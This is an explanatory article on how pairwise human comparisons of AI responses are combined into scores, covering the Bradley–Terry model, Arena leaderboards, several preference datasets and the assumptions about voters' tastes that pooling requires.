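# Aggregating differing public preferences over AI behaviour from pairwise comparisons

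## What is estimated when people compare AI responses in pairs?

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and picks the one they like better. AI developers use these comparisons to find out what people want from AI systems. The items may be two responses to the same question, two models, or two rules or policies that a model could follow. A single choice carries little information, so analysts combine many of them, usually into one score per item, and treat the ranking by score as the public's order of preference. But people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and a single score per item doesn't show that disagreement.

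The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the platform, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Each vote is recorded as a pair of models and a verdict. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also include the time, the language and the kind of task, but not the identity of the voter, who may have voted many times.

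Suppose a developer collects 100 such votes on each pair among three responses, A, B and C, and leaves ties aside. An item's win rate against another is the share of their votes that it takes. The results might look like this:

| | against A | against B | against C | average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 73% | 88% | 81% |
| B | 27% | – | 73% | 50% |
| C | 12% | 27% | – | 19% |

Tables like this one have three main uses. The most visible is ranking models on a leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for everyday chat using 9,241,799 votes. Companies also use comparisons to decide how a product should behave by default. They enter unreleased variants on Arena under codenames, and the company behind the site, formerly called LMArena, claims that votes have already changed which models get released and how developers train them. The least visible use is training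 a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score AI responses. Developers then use those scores to train the AI.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from votes to scores, an analyst needs an account of how people vote. The usual one begins with utility, a number for how much a person values an item. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their utilities, u_A and u_B:

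$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function. Equal utilities give 50%, and a growing gap pushes the chance towards 100% without ever reaching it.

The formula follows from a simple picture of a person casting a vote, which economists call random utility. The person does not perceive u_A exactly. At the moment of voting, the perceived value is V_A = u_A + ε_A, where ε_A is noise: a hasty reading, a mood, a detail that happens to catch the eye. B has its own noise, independent of A's, and the person picks whichever item has the higher perceived value. Now let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a value no higher than x is exp(−e^(−x)). If we write s_A for e raised to the power u_A, and s_B likewise, the chance that V_A is no higher than x becomes exp(−s_A e^(−x)).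 For A to win, V_A must land at some value x while V_B lands below it. Adding up the chances over every possible x gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} s_A e^{-x}\, e^{-s_A e^{-x}}\, e^{-s_B e^{-x}}\, dx = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The last step holds because the integrand is s_A/(s_A + s_B) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength s_A + s_B, and any density integrates to 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by s_A gives the logistic formula.

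Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report one rationale from psychology for using Gumbel noise instead of the more familiar normal noise. If a sensation is the strongest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends to a Gumbel in common cases, whereas if it is their average, its distribution tends to a normal, which leads to a different model. In practice the two models usually fit almost identically, so the choice matters little. The assumption of homogeneity of taste matters far more. It means that everyone has the same utilities and votes differ only through noise. This assumption is easy to miss in the algebra because it appears only as the lack of a voter subscript on u_A.

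Such a uniform public would produce the table above if its utilities for A, B and C were 1, 0 and −1. The gap of 1 between A and B gives A 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, of the votes, and B gets the same share against C. The gap of 2 between A and C gives A 88%. On this account, the 12% of votes for C over A come from people who value A more, as everyone does, but whose noise happened to favour C, rather than from a minority with different tastes. On another day, other people would cast those votes. If each person instead drew their noise once and kept it for life, the table would be the same, but each of those votes would express a settled preference for C.

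Both readings of the noise have a long history. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare sensations that vary from moment to moment, with normally distributed errors. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choices among more than two options, a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the odds between two items do not depend on which others are available). Daniel McFadden brought the approach into economics in the 1970s, where the random term also came to cover whatever the analyst cannot observe about the people choosing, including their tastes.

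### From votes to scores

In practice, the analyst has the votes and must estimate the utilities from them. Maximum-likelihood fitting does this by choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With only two items, the gap between their scores can be calculated directly. A split of 73 votes to 27 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is a gap of about 1. With more items, a computer adjusts all the scores together until no change makes the observed votes more probable. At those scores, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, every item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. In the example, A won 73 + 88 = 161 of its 200 votes, and scores of 1, 0 and −1 predict 161 wins, to the nearest whole vote.

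The basic model does not allow for ties, so *SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform for questions about scientific literature, counts each tie as one win for each side and every other vote as two wins for the preferred side. An item that has never lost has no finite best score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that a finite and unique answer exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Analysts can also add a penalty on extreme scores, which guarantees an answer whatever the votes.

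The fit determines only the differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes no predicted vote, so the analyst fixes the zero point by convention, such as by making the scores sum to zero. Leaderboards then rescale and shift the scores to resemble chess ratings. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its votes by Arena's method, sets the average of its own models at 1,000. On its scale, when two models' answers do not differ in style, a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes between them, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The three responses in the example would have ratings of about 1,174, 1,000 and 826 on this scale. At the top of the November leaderboard, the first model had 1,527 points and the second 1,520, so the first had an expected win rate of 51%.

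Pairwise comparisons measure only differences between items, so a high score doesn't show that people find an item acceptable. Chen and colleagues studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed over that period. The share of "both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please, and a ranking based only on the votes that picked a winner would not have shown this.

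A leaderboard's margins of error show how precisely the votes determine each score. In the sample run that comes with *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's rankings, the leading model scores 1,124, with a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131. The interval shrinks as votes accumulate, and it would do so even if the voters belonged to two camps that never agreed.

A fit of this kind also compresses the data heavily, because it has to reproduce the win rates of all 90,951 pairs among 427 AI models from 426 independent score differences. This leaves visible errors on Arena, where *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict.

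Reward models use the same formula but replace the list of scores with a function. In one widely used collection of human judgements of AI responses, Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears only once, and a separate score for each would be worthless. Instead, a neural network takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r. Training adjusts the network so that the logistic function of the difference between two values of r matches the recorded choices. The network can then score responses that no person has judged, and a developer can train an AI system to produce responses with high values of r. In this standard form, the network receives no information about the person who judged the responses, so it learns one r for everybody.

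### Three aims for a summary

Someone who wants to name the item that a public prefers could mean at least three things by it.

Pairwise comparisons can be used to estimate three different things. The first is the majority's choice, or Condorcet winner, which is the item that beats every other item by majority in pairwise votes. Some publics have no Condorcet winner, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is the item with the highest average utility across the whole population, which takes account of how much people care as well as which item they prefer. The third is the item with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against all the others. Hamilton and colleagues describe this score as an intuitive rating in its own right.

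If everyone has the same utilities, the same item comes first on all three measures. The item with the highest utility has the highest average by definition. It also beats each rival more than half the time, and its win rate against any given opponent is higher than any other item's. In the example, that item is A, and a developer doesn't need to choose among the measures.

Suppose a public has three groups, and an assistant could answer everyday questions in one of three ways by default. A is a brief reply, B is a brief reply with an explanation, and C is a step-by-step walk-through in plain language. Everybody's utilities are invented numbers on a common scale from 0 to 10. For simplicity, each person always votes for whichever of two options has the higher utility for them.

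| Group | Share of public | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a hurry | 55% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| People who want reasons | 30% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| People who cannot follow the other two | 15% | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The brief reply (A) is the Condorcet winner, since the first group alone gives it 55% of comparisons against either rival. The explained reply (B) has the highest average win rate, at 65%, because it wins 45% of comparisons against A and 85% against the walk-through (C). A averages 55% and C 30%. But C has the highest average utility, at 4.35 against 3.85 for B and 3.65 for A, because it matters so much to the people who need it.

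Majority choice needs no assumption about how strongly people feel, but it also leaves out strength of feeling. Here the first group would lose little by giving way, while the third group loses nearly everything when it is outvoted. Average utility includes that loss, but it assumes that a point of utility means the same for everyone, which the votes cannot confirm. If the third group valued C at 5 instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but B would have the highest average. The average win rate is easy to compute from the votes alone, but it depends on the list of candidates. B leads because it does so well against C, and if the developer dropped C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%.

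If each pair received the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would give a single ranking with B at the top, because the model then orders items by their average win rate.

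## Who has been asked, and how much do they disagree?

That example used three invented groups. Several teams have studied how divided real publics are by asking people to judge AI behaviour and recording who they were. How much disagreement the teams found depends partly on whom they asked and partly on the options they offered.

### Who took part and what they compared

Arena has by far the most votes. It claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, totals that Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* dates to June 2026. Its leaderboard for everyday chat used only about 5.8 million votes as of 11 April 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Arena also ranks models for images, video, web search and coding, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

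Anyone who visits Arena can vote, so its voters are self-selected rather than sampled. They cast about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some conversations involve only one model and give them nothing to compare. Because the vote data don't identify voters, the number of votes per person is unknown.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful sample of whole populations. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults for it, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States by race as well. Participants saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, such as "Who were the Normans?" or "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four answers to each.

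The team made sure that the answers expressed different values. One answer in each set was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3. Of the other three, two leaned in opposite directions and one was balanced. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression, which includes tolerance and individual autonomy. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The team then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

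The same researchers also built Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 choices made by 3,603 people in the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling company. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation, and the median annotator made 67 choices. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so an analyst can see directly where people disagree.

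PRISM, a dataset from 2024, can't be used to compare different people's judgments of the same prompt, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person judged each. Its 1,500 participants compared answers from 21 models, and the median participant made 19 choices. They were English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, with samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census.

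OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a smaller group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It chose prompts for which the best behaviour is debatable, and generated three responses to represent different opinions, plus one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses for between 5 and 20 prompts. Ranking four responses puts six pairs in order, so each person supplied the equivalent of 30 to 120 pairwise votes.

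Other researchers have asked people which traits they prefer in an AI system, rather than which answers. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a discrete-choice experiment, which uses people's choices between bundles of features to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The 829 participants, living in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, each imagined using AI for a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a course of study, and then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system had four traits, picked at random from 11 principles that recur in published guidelines on AI ethics, such as privacy, fairness and solidarity.

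*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar technique to policy. Its questionnaire contains nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and respondents choose one from each pair. The proposals differ in purpose (such as protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), in who develops the rules, and in whether the rules are national or international. Respondents also say how strongly they support or oppose each proposal, which shows whether they would accept both or neither.

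| Collection | People | What they compared | Choices per person | How the team combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to the site | Two models' answers | Unknown | Bradley–Terry scores |
| YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000, representative of five countries | Four answers with different values | 20 | Average value score for each person |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired annotators in five countries | Four responses | 67 (median) | None; the individual choices are public |
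| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries | Responses from 21 models | 19 (median) | None; the individual choices are public |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Four responses, ranked | 5–20 rankings | Average position in the rankings |
| Carroll and colleagues | 829 in four countries | Two systems with four traits each | 11 | Logit model, pooled and then by group |

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), describes OpenAI's method of combining rankings, which averages the positions people give each response. This produces the same order as the Borda score, because a response's average position depends only on how often people place other responses above it.

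### Differences between named groups

Zhang and colleagues found similar distributions of value scores in all five countries, and they suspect this is because their prompts were about ordinary tasks. Inglehart and Welzel derived the two dimensions from answers about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries do differ. People in different countries have much less reason to disagree over a prompt about travel plans or a blog headline.

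Larger national differences appear when people choose among ethical traits. Carroll and colleagues fitted a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which a system's utility is the sum of the weights for its traits. Across all participants, privacy had the largest weight and solidarity the smallest. The pooled weights imply that a system with privacy would win 56% of the votes against an otherwise identical system with solidarity instead. The country estimates imply about 52% in China and 60% in Australia. Chinese participants also gave much less weight than Australians to avoiding harm.

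National culture may not explain all of this gap, because the Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform and were younger than the American ones, with an average age of 33 compared with 42.

Participants' priorities also changed with the use they imagined for the AI. They gave more weight to avoiding harm when they imagined a medical system, and fairness became the trait they valued most for loan decisions. A single ranking of traits would therefore depend on how many participants the researchers assigned to each use.

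*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares rankings of AI models across demographic groups and finds that they differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries.

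Differences in rank can exaggerate how much people's preferences differ, though, because closely matched models, such as the top two on Arena's November leaderboard, change places easily.

Besides comparing responses, PRISM participants described in a few sentences, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified these descriptions by the values they mention and looked for demographic patterns. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for a friendly or caring AI, a large gap given that only 23% of all participants asked for one. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely. These estimates adjust for other characteristics, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined many values without prior hypotheses,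 so they treat the patterns as leads for later work.

### Differences within groups

People of the same age and country can still want different things. Carroll and colleagues looked for such differences with a latent class model, which sorts people into a few types by their pattern of choices and estimates separate trait weights for each type. A model with four types fitted best. The table below converts each type's weights into win rates for a system with the named trait against an otherwise identical system with solidarity instead.

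| Type | Share of participants | Win rate of privacy | Win rate of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centred | 13% | 83% | 53% |
| Balanced | 32% | 56% | 54% |
| Disengaged | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 66% | 89% |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | 56% | 54% |

The pooled win rates describe only the balanced type well. The other two-thirds of participants fall into a small group that cares intensely about privacy, another that cares intensely about safety, and a large, disengaged group with hardly any preference. The four types also fitted the votes better than separate weights for each country and use did, and with fewer parameters. Group membership still varied somewhat by country. Chinese participants were 16 percentage points more likely to be in the disengaged group, and Australians 12 points less likely. Age, gender and attitudes to AI made no clear difference.

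It's less clear what the disengaged group wants. Responsibility was the only trait with a weight clearly above zero, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who click without reading also produce weights near zero, and the experiment checked attention only at the start. Even with four types, most individual choices are hard to predict. On a scale where 0 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect prediction, the pooled model scores 0.03 and the four-type model scores 0.07.

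In the YouGov survey, too, people within a country differed from each other far more than countries did. Most people scored near the middle of both dimensions, but each country had many people in every corner, including some who consistently favoured traditional answers and others who favoured secular ones.

Some of that spread must be noise, so it overstates how much people's settled tastes differ. Each participant answered about seven prompts on each of the two dimensions. If everyone had the same tastes and chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers, about a quarter would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 by luck after seven choices. Separating taste from noise takes statistical tests. The similarity between countries is more reliable, because the noise largely cancels out in a sample of 3,000.

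The AI models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which values their answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers. On at least one of these two dimensions, 59% of people scored lower than every model, although noise in people's scores also makes this figure less certain.

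People can only vote for answers they see, so the choice of answers can affect how much disagreement a study measures. When the team drew four answers to the same prompt from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

An experiment with PRISM's prompts shows that models learn less from preference data when the responses being compared are alike. The researchers replaced the human voters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional values, and used its choices to train two Llama models towards that value. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones on that value only about half the time. With deliberately varied responses,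 they won around 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the value consistently in both cases, but the original responses differed little on it. Low disagreement in a dataset may therefore mean only that the responses were similar.

The written descriptions in PRISM avoid this problem, since people could ask for anything. Even truthfulness, the most common value, appeared in only 49% of the descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter. People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims backed by experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that political correctness might suppress.

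People directly disagreed on a few issues. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what an AI may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. These groups are small parts of the sample, and people who didn't mention an issue may still care about it. Classifying the descriptions also required judgement, and two people who coded the same descriptions agreed only moderately.

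People's votes can also differ from what they ask for, because a vote applies to the whole response, including mistakes the voter hasn't noticed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations and found two cases in which the user picked the response with the most errors.

OpenAI reports the most agreement of any of these studies. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by the rules of the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not agreement among participants. The figure could be the same whether every participant disagreed with the model on a fifth of the questions or a fifth of participants disagreed with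 it on all of them. OpenAI used the study to find preferences that participants shared, and left disagreement among them to later research.

CoVal shows that disagreement in more detail. In the original study, participants had also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the Islamic context.

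The team published all these criteria and a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They used each list to score how well responses met its criteria, then tested the scores on new rankings by 982 people. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual choices. When the team averaged people's rankings into one order for each prompt, the scores matched that order for about 75% of pairs.

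The gap between these two figures gives a rough idea of how divided the participants were. If they had split 70 to 30 on every pair, a score that sided with the majority on three-quarters of the pairs would match 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of individual choices. So a typical majority was probably somewhat above 70%, though we can't tell from the votes alone how much of the rest was a real minority and how much was noise.

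The short list predicted the crowd's order as well as the full list did, even though it leaves out the conflicting criteria. This is only weak evidence that the conflicts don't matter, because all three responses in the test were versions of the one the crowd had originally ranked first. People who had wanted a different kind of answer couldn't vote for one.

### How much one person's votes can show

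Most of these studies collect a few votes from each of many people, which is a sensible way to estimate an average but leaves each person's own tastes uncertain. If someone evenly split between traditional and secular answers cast all their votes on that choice, the 95% margin of error on their personal win rate would be about 30 percentage points either way after 11 votes. It would be about 22 points with PRISM's median of 19 votes and 12 points with Community Alignment's 67. A person's actual votes cover many prompts or traits, so the margin on any one question is wider.

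Carroll and colleagues had only 11 choices from each participant and ten trait weights to estimate, with solidarity fixed at zero, so fitting each person separately would have been close to guesswork. Types allow the model to pool choices from people who seem alike. However, the types describe average patterns, and a person with unusual tastes is still assigned to the nearest one.

Asking people the same question twice would help, because someone with a settled preference should give the same answer both times. But each participant in the YouGov survey judged a given prompt only once, so someone who would have chosen differently the next day looks the same in the data as someone with firm views.

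Having several people judge the same prompt shows where they disagree, but the number of people per prompt is again small. CoVal has about 17 participants per prompt, and many prompts in the overlapping part of Community Alignment may have few more than the minimum of ten. If ten people split six to four, the wider public could easily lean the other way. A research team that can collect only a fixed number of votes has to trade a clearer view of each prompt against a clearer view of each person.

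## What must be true of people's tastes before their votes can be pooled?

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes treats the public as a single person who votes many times. This is accurate if people have the same utilities, vote with the same amount of noise, judge items along one dimension of value, and cast independent votes. Real voters probably violate all four assumptions to some degree, but some violations do more harm than others. For instance, differences in noise can distort predicted win rates but still leave the items in the right order.

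### Four assumptions about the voters

If everyone has the same tastes, there can be no groups such as the privacy-centred and safety-conscious types that Carroll and colleagues found. But the Bradley–Terry formula also holds when tastes differ, if each person's Gumbel noise is drawn once and stays fixed as a settled taste (see the first section).

But this works only if a person's draws for different items are independent. Knowing that someone loves one step-by-step answer would then tell us nothing about whether they would love another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model predicts the same average utility for an item a person hasn't judged, whatever that person has chosen before. Real tastes are usually correlated across items, so independence is hard to believe of any public with recognisable groups.

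The assumption about noise is easier to see with the inverse temperature, β, written into the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

A pooled model gives everyone the same β, which the standard formula sets to 1. Halving β has the same effect as halving every gap in utility. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β lowers how often someone picks the better item from 90% to 75%. At a β of zero, they would pick at random. People who read both responses closely and people who skim them are unlikely to have the same β.

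The pooled model also places every item on a single scale and assumes that votes between two items depend only on the distance between them. Psychologists call this simple scalability. If A beats B and B beats C, then A and C are the furthest apart, so A's win rate against C must be at least as high as A's against B and B's against C.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes an experiment with snacks that breaks this rule. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. On a single scale, KitKat should then have won at least 84% of choices against fruit snacks, but it won only 61%. One explanation is that people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare. But Si shows that four groups with completely settled tastes would produce the same figures:

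| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Everyone in this table has a single scale of their own, but the public has no shared scale because some people put fruit at the top and others put it at the bottom.

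Differences in taste can't explain every failure of this kind. Suppose A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time, and A beat C only 60% of the time. If people's tastes were settled, at most 10% could prefer B to A and at most 10% could prefer C to B, so at least 80% would prefer A to C. Si proves that noisy voters can't produce these win rates either, as long as each voter has a single scale. Some pairs would therefore have to be harder to compare than others.

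Votes aren't independent when one person votes repeatedly and has tastes of their own. Suppose half of the public always chooses A and half always chooses B. If 100 people cast one vote each, the 95% margin of error on A's win rate is about 10 percentage points. If 10 people cast 10 votes each, it is about 31 points, but a standard fit would still give 10. People who vote often also pull the scores towards their own tastes. Arena's public data don't identify voters, so an outside analyst can't correct for either problem.

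Some evidence suggests that Arena's votes vary more than independent votes would. In a log of votes from 2023 and 2024, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds about 1.7 times the expected variance, so accurate margins of error would be about 30% wider than those that assume independent votes. Repeat voters could cause this, but so could scores that fit some pairs of models badly.

Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical theory also assumes that the choice of items to compare is unrelated to their quality.

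### Irrelevant alternatives and the product rule

Duncan Luce's route to the Bradley–Terry formula needs neither utilities nor noise. It starts from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Luce's choice axiom puts this into a formula. If S is a short menu taken from a longer menu T, then

$$P_S(A) = \frac{P_T(A)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

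Suppose people choosing among four responses pick A 40% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 10%. The axiom implies that A would win 40/(40 + 20), or 67%, of votes against B alone. If each response's strength, s, is its share of the four-way vote, this is the formula s_A/(s_A + s_B) from the first section, and the odds of A over B are s_A/s_B.

The rule for pairs follows by multiplying two sets of odds, so that the strength of B cancels:

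$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} \times \frac{P(B \text{ beats } C)}{P(C \text{ beats } B)} = \frac{s_A}{s_B} \times \frac{s_B}{s_C} = \frac{s_A}{s_C} = \frac{P(A \text{ beats } C)}{P(C \text{ beats } A)}$$

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good proposed this condition in 1955, and Luce and Patrick Suppes later named it the product rule. The first section's table of 100 votes per pair satisfies it. A beat B and B beat C, each at odds of 2.7 to 1, so A should beat C at about 7.4 to 1, which matches the 88% in the table.

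Conversely, if the win rates for every three items obey the product rule, and no win rate is 0% or 100%, then a Bradley–Terry model fits them all exactly. Any item can serve as a benchmark, and every other item's score is the logarithm of its odds of beating that benchmark. The product rule guarantees that the difference between any two of these scores equals the log odds for that pair. Leaderboards rely on the rule when they rank two models that have rarely been compared directly, because they infer the odds between them from their results against other models.

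IIA is a stronger condition than the product rule. Gérard Debreu showed this in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with red and blue buses. Suppose half the public prefers a brief reply and half prefers a walk-through. A developer then adds a second walk-through, worded slightly differently, and people split evenly between the two versions. Every pair now divides the votes 50 to 50, so the product rule holds. IIA implies that when all three are offered together, a third of people would choose each one, so two-thirds would choose a walk-through. But the people who prefer a brief reply have no reason to change their minds, so the true split is 50% for the brief reply and 25% for each walk-through.

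This problem can't be detected from votes on pairs alone. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* looked for it by having four language models choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. When the menu included answers from two unrelated models, A and B, the odds of choosing B's answer over A's were about 10% higher if the third answer came from a close relative of A than if it came from another unrelated model of similar strength. The relative's answer drew choices mainly from A's, as Debreu's example predicts.

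Part of this effect came from pooling different prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, and when the researchers compared choices prompt by prompt, the shift fell to about 3%, which could be chance. Pooling prompts can therefore cause the same problem as pooling groups of people, because choices may obey IIA on each prompt and still break it when pooled. The judges were AI systems, though. In choices by PRISM's human participants, the researchers found a clear shift for only one pair of related models.

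### Pooling two groups

The same thing happens to the product rule when an analyst pools two groups. In one example, the groups are equal in size, and their utilities for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) in the first group and (0, 3, 0) in the second, with β equal to 1 for everyone. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and the pooled win rate is the average of the two groups' win rates.

| | First group | Second group | Pooled win rate | Pooled odds |
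|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 4.7% | 38.9% | 0.637 |
| B over C | 73.1% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 5.32 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 2.23 |

From the first two rows, the product rule predicts odds of 0.637 × 5.32 = 3.39 for A over C, or a win rate of 77.2%. The actual rate is 69.0%. The rule fails because pooling averages the groups' win rates, while the rule multiplies odds. Averaged win rates obey the rule only in special cases, such as the independent Gumbel tastes described above.

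No set of scores can match all three pooled rates. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 36.3% of the time, B beats C 81.6% of the time, and A beats C 71.6% of the time. Each prediction differs from the pooled rate by 2.6 percentage points, and collecting more votes would not reduce this error.

B beats both rivals and A beats C, so the pooled votes contain no majority cycle. The win rates also fit on a single scale, because B's win rate against C is the highest of the three. An analyst who saw only the pooled votes might conclude that everyone has the same tastes and that the logistic curve has slightly the wrong shape. A failure of the product rule is therefore weaker evidence of differing tastes than the snack figures, which no curve on a shared scale could fit.

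### When votes fit exactly

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition for a set of votes to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Let N(A, B) be the share of all votes in which A wins and B loses. The votes fit if and only if each item has some positive number h such that, for every pair that people compare,

$$\frac{N(A, B)}{N(B, A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

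The score of A is then the logarithm of h(A). For a reward model, the condition must hold separately for each prompt.

The condition means that the odds between A and B must split into a part that depends only on A and a part that depends only on B. In a loop of comparisons from A to B to C and back to A, every h appears once on the top and once on the bottom, so the three ratios multiply to 1. In the two-group example they multiply to 1.52. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same test in logarithms, where the log-odds around any three items must add up to zero for one score per item to fit.

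Pukdee and colleagues also describe the condition in terms of how the data arise. Suppose someone builds a dataset by drawing each winning response from one distribution and each losing response, independently, from another. Write p₊(A) for the chance of drawing A as a winner and p₋(A) for the chance of drawing it as a loser. The ratio of votes for A over B to votes for B over A is

$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)}$$

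which has the required form. An item's score is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears among the winners than among the losers. The converse is slightly weaker. If a set of votes fits a Bradley–Terry model, a dataset with independent winners and losers could have produced the same win rates, but the real votes may have come about in some other way.

Developers can sometimes make the condition hold by taking good responses from one source and bad ones from another. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail if developers make a good response by editing a bad one, because the good response then depends on the bad one.

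When the condition fails, more data can't make the model's predictions accurate. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points when the condition held but was still 6.6 points when it didn't.

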